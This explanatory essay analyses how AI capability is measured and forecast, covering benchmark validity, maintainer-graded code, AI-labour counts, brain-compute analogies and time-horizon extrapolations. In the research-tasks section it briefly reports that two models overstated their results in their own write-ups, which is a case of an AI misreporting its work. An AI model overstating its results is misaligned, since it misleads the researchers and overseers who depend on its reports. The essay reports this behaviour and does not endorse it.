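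The kind of work explains more of the difference in results. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas many of the freelance projects require 3D models, architectural drawings, video or audio. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. The few successes included written reports, code for interactive charts, logos and simple audio editing. Several of these resemble GDPval tasks or need little visual checking.

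Both tests also leave out much of what professionals do. Neither includes teamwork or conversations with clients. GDPval's requests also contain all the context the AI needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Working out what the client wants is part of most jobs, but GDPval's main score hardly measures it.

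This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Suppose a financial analyst spends 40% of the week on reports like those in GDPval and 60% on meetings, phone calls and finding out what the reports should cover. If an AI matches the analyst on 74% of the reports, it can do somewhere between 30% (0.4 × 74%) and 90% of the analyst's work as well as the analyst, depending on how much of the other 60% it can do. Adding a thousand more reports to the test would make the 74% more precise but would barely narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the part of the job that wasn't tested.

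An expert-level score is therefore evidence about expert work only if the test samples what experts do. GDPval and the freelance projects sample much more of that work than exam questions, which partly reward recall, but each is evidence only about the kind of work it includes.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

In software, researchers can compare automatic scoring with expert judgement on the same piece of work. Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs.

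The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

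The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

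Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has turned the maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the original version in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how a later version is graded, using hidden tests and a rubric that maintainers wrote. The rubric covers whether the change works, damages other code, and follows the project's style. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, an older type of coding benchmark, but 29.3% on the original FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so stricter standards account for only part of that gap.

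Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The scores at its launch show how much the choice of tasks can affect a comparison between models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
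| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models scored within eight points of one another on version 1.1, but their scores span 22 points on version 2.0. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to last, so the company evidently did not design the new version to favour it.

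Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in November, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That month, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported a score of 47.3% for Opus 5.5, up 1.8 points from October. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by the same 1.8 points, so the lead is too small to show which model is better.

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is an average of rubric points, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and every other change gets a weighted share of the points. Fable 5.2 could have earned 49.1% with perfect marks on about half the tasks and zeros on the rest, or with about 70% of the points on seven tasks out of ten. At least 49% of its changes must have met all the essential criteria, since no change can score more than 100%. Comparing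 the score with a programmer's would also require scoring human work on the same rubric. People may not get full marks either, since METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human work they saw.

### Research tasks and new methods

AI companies can also observe how their models do on the work their own researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

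These tasks are real work, so they represent a researcher's job better than most benchmarks do. But they include only what researchers chose to hand over. If researchers keep the hardest problems for themselves, 46% is too high an estimate for all research tasks of that length. Researchers who saw the agents improve also probably gave them harder tasks, in which case the agents improved by more than the rise from 23% to 46% suggests.

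Carrying out a task that someone else has defined is also different from having a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

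Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it. That prior knowledge also makes their results weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

The test does not show that AI can't come up with new ideas, because it covers a single invention, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were solving famous mathematical problems that same autumn. It also sets a very high standard. The human method is known because it worked, and many other researchers presumably tried ideas that didn't. A typical AI researcher given the same problem and budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. Testing several of them would show whether 15% is below or above expert level.

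## Counting AI labour in human equivalents

The scales so far rate AI systems one at a time, but the amount of work AI does also depends on how many copies are running. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, so a model as good as one competent analyst could do the work of one analyst or of a million. Human-equivalent labour expresses the total as the number of people it would take to do the same work.

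In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. Based on trends in early 2025, they estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. At these rates, AI's contribution would stay negligible only briefly. If AI did 1% as much research as people this year, it would do about 25% as much as people next year and about six times as much as people the year after.

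MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than the number of human researchers, because AI research effort rises 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, while the number of researchers rises 4%. That ratio depends on the period used, and monthly percentages would give 94. Comparing doubling times avoids this problem. At these rates, AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and the number of researchers every 17.7 years, which is 82 times as long.

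### Running costs at fixed quality

The number of AI copies that can run at once is the computing power available for running models divided by the computing power each copy uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and that the amount required per copy, at a fixed level of ability, falls tenfold a year. Under these estimates, the number of copies that can run at that level grows 25-fold a year.

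The tenfold figure comes mainly from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. By early 2025, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, cost about $0.04 and scored higher on MMLU (73.0%, compared with 64.8%). The price therefore fell 500-fold in a little over two years, or about 15-fold a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round down to tenfold.

They also argue from effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, the computation in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold and algorithms became about three times as efficient, so effective compute grew more than tenfold. They assume that doubling effective compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. Their footnote gives a weaker relationship for language models. Training computation scales with model size multiplied by the amount of data, and developers usually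 increase both together. Halving the size of a model of given ability therefore takes a fourfold gain in effective compute, and a tenfold gain cuts running costs by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2.

Later estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on which earlier model's performance the buyer wants to match. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report that found prices had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts list prices for capability, speed and other features, and finds that they fall 71% a year, or 3.4-fold.

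In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, because newer models often have lower prices per token but use more tokens. The cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate progress in algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can run them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left an improvement of about threefold a year.

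This threefold figure is closer to the right input for the calculation. Better chips lower the price of a token, but they also raise the world's total computing power, which MacAskill and Moorhouse count separately, so multiplying the fall in price by the growth in computing power counts the hardware gains twice. It also treats a cut in a company's profit margin as if it created more AI workers. With a threefold gain from algorithms and 2.5-fold growth in computing power, the AI population would grow 7.5-fold a year, rather than 25-fold.

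Even so, 7.5 may be too low for research. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Research needs models that score near the top, though the data for that range are thin.

A company that always uses the newest model may not be able to run more copies over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If computing power grew 2.5-fold while each task needed three times as much of it, the company could run about a sixth fewer tasks at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that companies would upgrade only if fewer, smarter AIs achieved more than a larger number of old ones, so their 25-fold estimate is conservative. That is reasonable, but the gain would then be in ability, which the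 number of copies doesn't measure.

### Computing power and human researchers

The estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power has held up better. MacAskill and Moorhouse based it on Epoch AI's finding that the total power of Nvidia's AI chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and rounded up because other companies also make chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total across all the major chip designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

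More recent growth is close to the original figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Nobody has measured what share of total computing power goes to running models rather than training them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this share stays constant.

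The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. It also estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's supply at that point. Once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

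The 4% growth rate for human researchers is a long-run average across the economy, and MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as an upper limit because the world's population grows by only about 1% a year. It is far too low for AI research itself, where the human workforce is growing rapidly alongside the AI one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses growth of about 2.4-fold a year in AI laboratory staff.

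### From 100,000 researchers to ten million

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. The world has roughly ten million human researchers, so the AI workforce would have to grow 100-fold to match them. If it grows g-fold a year, the time this takes is

months = 12 × ln(100) / ln(g)

With g at 25, that is 12 × 4.61 / 3.22, or 17 months. The conservative scenario assumes that training runs can no longer grow, that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and that computing power for running models doubles each year, so g is 5. The time is then 34 months, twice as long because 25 is 5².

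| Yearly growth | Basis | Time to reach 10 million | Time to reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | Trends of early 2025 | 17 months | 3.5 years |
| 7.5-fold | Algorithms 3-fold, computing power 2.5-fold | 27 months | 5.6 years |
| 5-fold | Conservative scenario | 34 months | 7 years |

Cutting the growth rate fivefold therefore only doubles the wait. At 4% growth a year, the number of human researchers would take 117 years to increase 100-fold, so AI would quickly overtake them under any of these assumptions.

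All these times are counted from the day the first 100,000 arrive, and the growth rate doesn't determine when that will be. Growth of 25-fold leads to ten million by the middle of the following year, whether that day falls in January 2028 or January 2040. The fall in running costs doesn't determine the date either. As METR (2026) points out, the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. Until some model can do an expert's research, there is no cost per expert to bring down. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore rely on a separate judgement, based on benchmarks and on how much further training can scale, that AI will probably match human research effort within two decades and could do so much sooner.

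### Counting the AI workforce today

A count of today's AI workers would give projections a starting point, but it depends on what counts as a worker. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, put the world total at just 6.8 million.

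The blog post assumes that a digital employee working 40 hours a week produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second, regardless of how much work those tokens accomplish. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, instead starts from finished work and estimates that half an hour on an H100, a standard Nvidia chip, replaces an hour of an expert's time. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. By this estimate, running them day and night could do the work of 14 million people on 40-hour weeks. The same conversion for all the AI chips then operating, equivalent to about 16 million H100s, gives 134 million people, about 20 times the blog post's figure.

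The larger numbers apply only to tasks that models can already do, and they leave out the people who check the results. They also hold only if the chips do nothing else, but companies need many of them for training and experiments.

### Effective compute and stages of schooling

Before forecasters counted copies of a model, many compared a single model with a person at some stage of life. The best-known example is a chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. It plots effective compute on a logarithmic axis against time, and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high school student. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, the line reached an automated AI researcher by about 2027 or 2028, after another jump as large as the one from preschooler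 to high school student.

The horizontal distances on such a chart are dates, and the vertical ones are based on estimates of varying quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training used 1.9 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase of about 11,000-fold, although the GPT-4 figure is uncertain by a factor of several. Better algorithms probably contributed another 5- to 50-fold, so effective compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching the model to hold a conversation, may have added another factor of 20, but that is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

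The school labels are an analogy. They imply that another 100,000-fold increase in computation would produce an equally large step in human terms, but no measurement of computation can show that. GPT-4 could outscore most high school students on exams but could not store new memories, which any preschooler can do.

### Comparing computers with brains

An older approach is to estimate how much computation a brain performs and predict when a machine will match it. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because programmers had written software that detected edges and motion in a similar way. He estimated that matching a retina took about a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

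Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy examined several ways to estimate how much computing power would match the human brain. One starts with synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. If each signal counts as 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second was enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

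These figures estimate the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used them to estimate training computation. In the simplest estimate, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10²⁴ operations to learn what an adult knows. Cotra also considered much larger totals, up to the computation in the whole evolution of nervous systems.

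| Comparison | What people measured or estimated | What the analogy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Instructions needed to do the retina's job | The rest of the brain works like the retina, in proportion to its size |
| Carlsmith | Numbers of synapses and their signalling rates | A few operations capture everything that matters in each signal |
| Cotra | Seconds of human learning, multiplied by Carlsmith's estimate | A machine needs about as much computation to learn as a person does |
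| Aschenbrenner | Training computation and progress in algorithms | Each large increase is worth a stage of schooling |

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as Cotra estimates a human uses in a lifetime, yet GPT-4 did not match an educated adult. Cotra's estimate could still be right, because evolution gives a child a head start that a model lacks, and the model's algorithms may waste most of the computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the estimate to gauge how inefficient the algorithms are. They suppose that a model trained with 10²⁹ operations would match a person, which would make it 100,000 times less efficient than a human learner and leave a great deal of room for better algorithms. If 10²⁶ operations were enough, the model would be only 100 times less efficient.

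### Many average workers and one exceptional one

Adding up workers makes sense for jobs like answering phones, where a hundred people can handle a hundred times as many calls as one person, but not for research. Tadepalli objects that the standard economic model of research adds up everyone's effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

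In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat "the world" at chess. His opponents were tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four world-class players had suggested options. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a sign that raising each AI's ability may be worth far more than adding copies, so their growth estimate is too low. But the result also counts against converting AIs that are worse than experts into a smaller number of experts. If 1,000 weak AIs can't solve a problem that one expert can, they aren't equivalent to any number of experts on that problem.

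The objection is much weaker once an AI is as good as the best people. Nobody can hire a second Radford, but a company could run a million copies of a model with the same ability. The example with 100,000 expert-level researchers starts with AI at that level, so it assumes away the difficulty.

Even excellent researchers duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow earlier economists in assuming that research speed rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75. Under this assumption, 100 times as many researchers work about 32 times as fast, and 25 times as many work about 11 times as fast. They cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute around half of this apparent loss to researchers' average ability falling as the profession expands. Copies of a model would not become less able as their number grew, but they may share blind spots and pursue the same ideas, which would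 make the duplication worse.

### An uneven AI as a whole worker

An AI that is far better than people at some tasks and useless at others is hard to count in human equivalents. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that producing one year of its output by experiment would have taken 300 billion hours of research. At 2,000 hours each, that is a year's work for 150 million people, 15 times the number of researchers in the world. AlphaFold was an important advance, but it did not make science 15 times as productive. Nobody would have paid 150 million people to find those structures, so the cost of doing its work with people greatly exaggerates its value.

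Tadepalli offers a better way to count. In this model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and AI can do a share α of them. People concentrate on the rest. However many AIs are running, L human researchers with their help can do no more than

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, unlimited AI copies make 1,000 researchers as productive as about 5,900 if AI can do half the tasks, and as about 370,000 if it can do 90% of them. With σ at 0, where tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the limits are only 2,000 and 10,000.

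The value of a million AI workers who can do half a job therefore depends on how many people remain to do the other half, so they can't be counted as a million people, or as half a million. Teaching AI new tasks raises the limit set by the number of people but doesn't create more AI workers, so the existing copies have to cover more work. Tadepalli concludes that software progress can speed itself up indefinitely, without more chips or people, only if AI's range of tasks and its efficiency both improve fast enough.

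When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, randomly varying published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. It is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that the odds of such a feedback loop are roughly even. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of cases, and uncertainty about its rate of improvement mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

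### Experiments and waiting

Extra researchers also help less when they are short of equipment or have to wait for results. A drug trial takes years however many people design it, and an AI researcher may wait days for a training run. Tadepalli's model leaves out these limits, since it includes the chips that run AI workers but not those needed for experiments. Studies that Tadepalli cites disagree about whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

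MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these limits would slow progress, but still expect a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine did not advance at all. Where experiments are scarce, AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best ones, analysing old data and building simulations. People would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories, and later to automate them with robots.

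Their calculation has a wide margin. With the usual allowance for duplication and for ideas becoming harder to find, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Fivefold growth a year for ten years gives almost ten million-fold. But the extra allowance is a guess, and if some experiments can't be sped up, more thinking won't make up for the delay.

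In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher formula for the case where researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. The speed of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Making progress ten times as fast takes about 22 times as much effort under their main assumption about duplication, but about 163,000 times as much under this formula. If effort grew 25-fold a year, the formula would still give about 130 years of progress in a decade, but 7.5-fold growth would give 86 years and fivefold growth 70. These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Under this formula, whether a decade brings a century of progress depends on how fast running costs actually fall.

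## Extrapolating capability into the future

Forecasting what one AI system will be able to do requires the same inputs as forecasting the AI workforce: a starting value, a growth rate and a target. Time horizons are the simplest example because they are measured in hours and have grown roughly exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the measure, used tasks that take people a month as a target and predicted that AI would be able to automate many software tasks of that length within five years.

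### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. If the starting value is 16, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167 / 16 = 10.4, which is 3.4 doublings. The wait is

months = T × log₂(target / start)

where T is the doubling time in months. At METR's original estimate of seven months, the wait is 24 months, which puts month-long tasks in spring 2028. At 4.3 months, the rate for models released since 2023, it is 15 months. At 105 days, which lies between METR's two estimates for models released since 2024, it is 12 months.

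The 16 hours is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Repeating the calculation from both ends of the interval gives these waits, in months from April 2026:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | T = 7 months | T = 4.3 months | T = 105 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 | 7 | 5.5 |

The projected date could therefore be anywhere from September 2026 to October 2028. The earliest date has already passed, but METR's spring task set can't test the forecast because its longest task takes a person at most 30 hours.

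### Where the errors come from

The estimated starting point ranges from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. This uncertainty shifts the projected date by the same 2.7 doublings for every target, so it is a smaller share of the wait for distant targets. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target. Increasing the doubling time from 105 days to seven months adds 12 months to the wait for a working month, but 25 months to the wait for a working year of 2,000 hours.

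These two errors are connected because the latest horizon also helps determine the trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the doubling time between the two models was 5.1 months, and at that rate the horizon would reach a working month in 22 months. If it was 55 hours, the doubling time was 3.7 months, and the horizon would get there in six months. A lower estimate of the latest horizon therefore also gives a slower trend, so the two errors add up.

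The shape of the growth curve hardly matters until the target is distant. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. The wait until AI can do tasks that take a person a working month falls from 15 months to 13, but the wait for tasks that take a working year falls from 30 months to 22. If each doubling is 10% longer instead, the waits are 16 and 41 months. Shrinking doublings can describe a few years of acceleration, but they can't continue for long, because infinitely many of them would fit into 43 months.

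More tasks and more human timings would reduce the first two errors, but they would help less with a fourth problem: a 167-hour horizon may not mean the same thing as a two-hour one. A model could reach 167 hours on self-contained programming tasks and still be unable to do an employee's job for a month.

### Whether progress has sped up

Most disputes about projections concern the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined this rate on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

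The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, which already means exponential growth in hours when fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon. Another used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and a separate line for all other models. The rest were a line with at most one bend, a line that steepens very gradually, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

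Epoch AI tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit old data. It fitted the curve to the early models, measured the error in its predictions for later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main score was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways and reached the same conclusions each time. One of the four filled in the days between record-setting models so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

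Progress accelerated on three of the four measures, compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, the best predictions came from the pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the accelerating curves did about as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This seriously limits forecasting, because the pair of lines implies steady progress from now on, while the hyperbola implies explosive growth. Using the pair of lines also requires knowing that a new type of model has arrived, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known.

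A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have tried hardest to improve. The measures also overlap, since FrontierMath problems count towards both the mathematics index and the general one. Lewis argues that the general index and the time horizon may have steepened together because of a shared flaw in measurement. For software tasks, the evidence still favours a doubling time of 4.3 months or 105 days over one of seven months. Nobody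 has shown that the faster rates apply to work that a program can't check.

### The case for an S-curve

Exponential growth in the real world eventually slows, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the bend may be close or already past. They fitted this curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025:

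h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer hours each month. Their best estimate of t₀ was 6 June 2025.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the projected curve's inflection point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the same task set, so the curve has to level off below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, exceeded that ceiling with its first published horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours is more than three times the ceiling.

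The S-curve had looked convincing because it fitted the 15 models much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 rather than 340. These correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon by a tenth is an error of 14 minutes, while missing GPT-4's by half is an error of about two. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so errors count in proportion to each model's horizon. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had fitted it to. They acknowledge these problems and describe their work as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

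METR's more general reason for distrusting S-curves is that data from before the bend can't locate the ceiling. If an exponential has reached five hours, an S-curve with the same early growth would be at 4.8 hours with a ceiling of 100 hours, and at 5.0 with a ceiling of 10,000. Horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, so no one could tell these curves apart. For the same reason, METR can't rule out a ceiling of 100 hours.

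Ge and colleagues' other model is harder to dismiss. It separates the ability of the base model, before any training in reasoning, from the gain that reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

In this formula, b is base ability, r is the quality of reasoning, and the two constants set how much each contributes. Both b and r follow S-curves. Because they are multiplied, better reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability has flattened. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows at a gradually falling rate until the last of them bends, then levels off. Steady growth over many years would then need regular breakthroughs. Their estimates put the bend for base ability in November 2024 and the bend for reasoning in June 2026.

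This model and METR's seven-month exponential give similar values until July 2026 and diverge after that. The horizons of spring 2026 were above both projections. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours on METR's newer task set gives about eight hours for April 2026, just below the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval. METR has no precise horizons for the second half of the year, when the predicted plateau should have begun to show. Other evidence from those months counts against a plateau, including the exponential progress on checkable tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

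### Projected dates for passing human experts

When a capability scale includes human tiers, a trend line can be used to estimate when AI will reach each tier. In its single-axis study, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab drew a straight line through the top three models at each date. The line reaches the top performers' tier in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. In August 2026, the Lab's four-axis study took the best score to date on each skill and extended it at the rate of the previous 18 months.

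| Scale | Human tier | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Single axis, technical and scientific tests | Top performer | October 2027 |
| Abstract reasoning | Domain expert | Spring 2027 |
| Abstract reasoning | Top performer | Mid-2028 |
| Long practical tasks | Committee of domain experts | Mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge | Every tier | Already passed |

The dates differ mainly because the studies use the same tier names for different tests. The single-axis study left out the abstract puzzles, and on the remaining tests AI passed domain experts in 2025. The four-axis study gave the puzzles their own axis, where the same experts were still ahead in August 2026. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra is well above expert committees on the single scale, but the four-axis study projected that AI would not pass them on long tasks until mid-2027.

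A single scale also averages fast and slow progress. Models far surpassed people in scientific knowledge before they matched average adults at puzzles, so a combined trend line reaches each tier between the dates for the separate skills. The October 2027 date for top performers is therefore too late an estimate for answering science questions and too early for solving unfamiliar problems.

The ten-month interval around October 2027 is too narrow. To get from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 to the top performers' 4.53 in October 2027, capability must grow by about 0.8 units a year. A five-point error in the two human scores behind the top-performer tier can shift that tier's level by about half a unit. At that growth rate, the date moves by seven or eight months, which is most of the interval's width.

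Epoch AI's index gives a rough check. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in a little over a year, about 14 points a year. The top performers score somewhere between 175 and 190. At the same rate, AI would reach them between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This estimate agrees with the Lab's date but depends on the same two human scores.

The four-axis study reports its uncertainty more fully. Its table is based on six of its ten runs, in which the 95% intervals span several years but all end by 2035. The other four runs, which place the human tiers differently, give earlier dates for long tasks and later ones for puzzles.

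### Computing power and reinforcement learning

All these projections assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at a similar pace. One driver is computing power. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) estimated that training computation grew about 3.5-fold a year, because spending grew 2.6-fold and each dollar bought 1.35 times as much computation as the year before. Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold a year, almost the same rate. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the long-run trend in horizons will slow when companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly.

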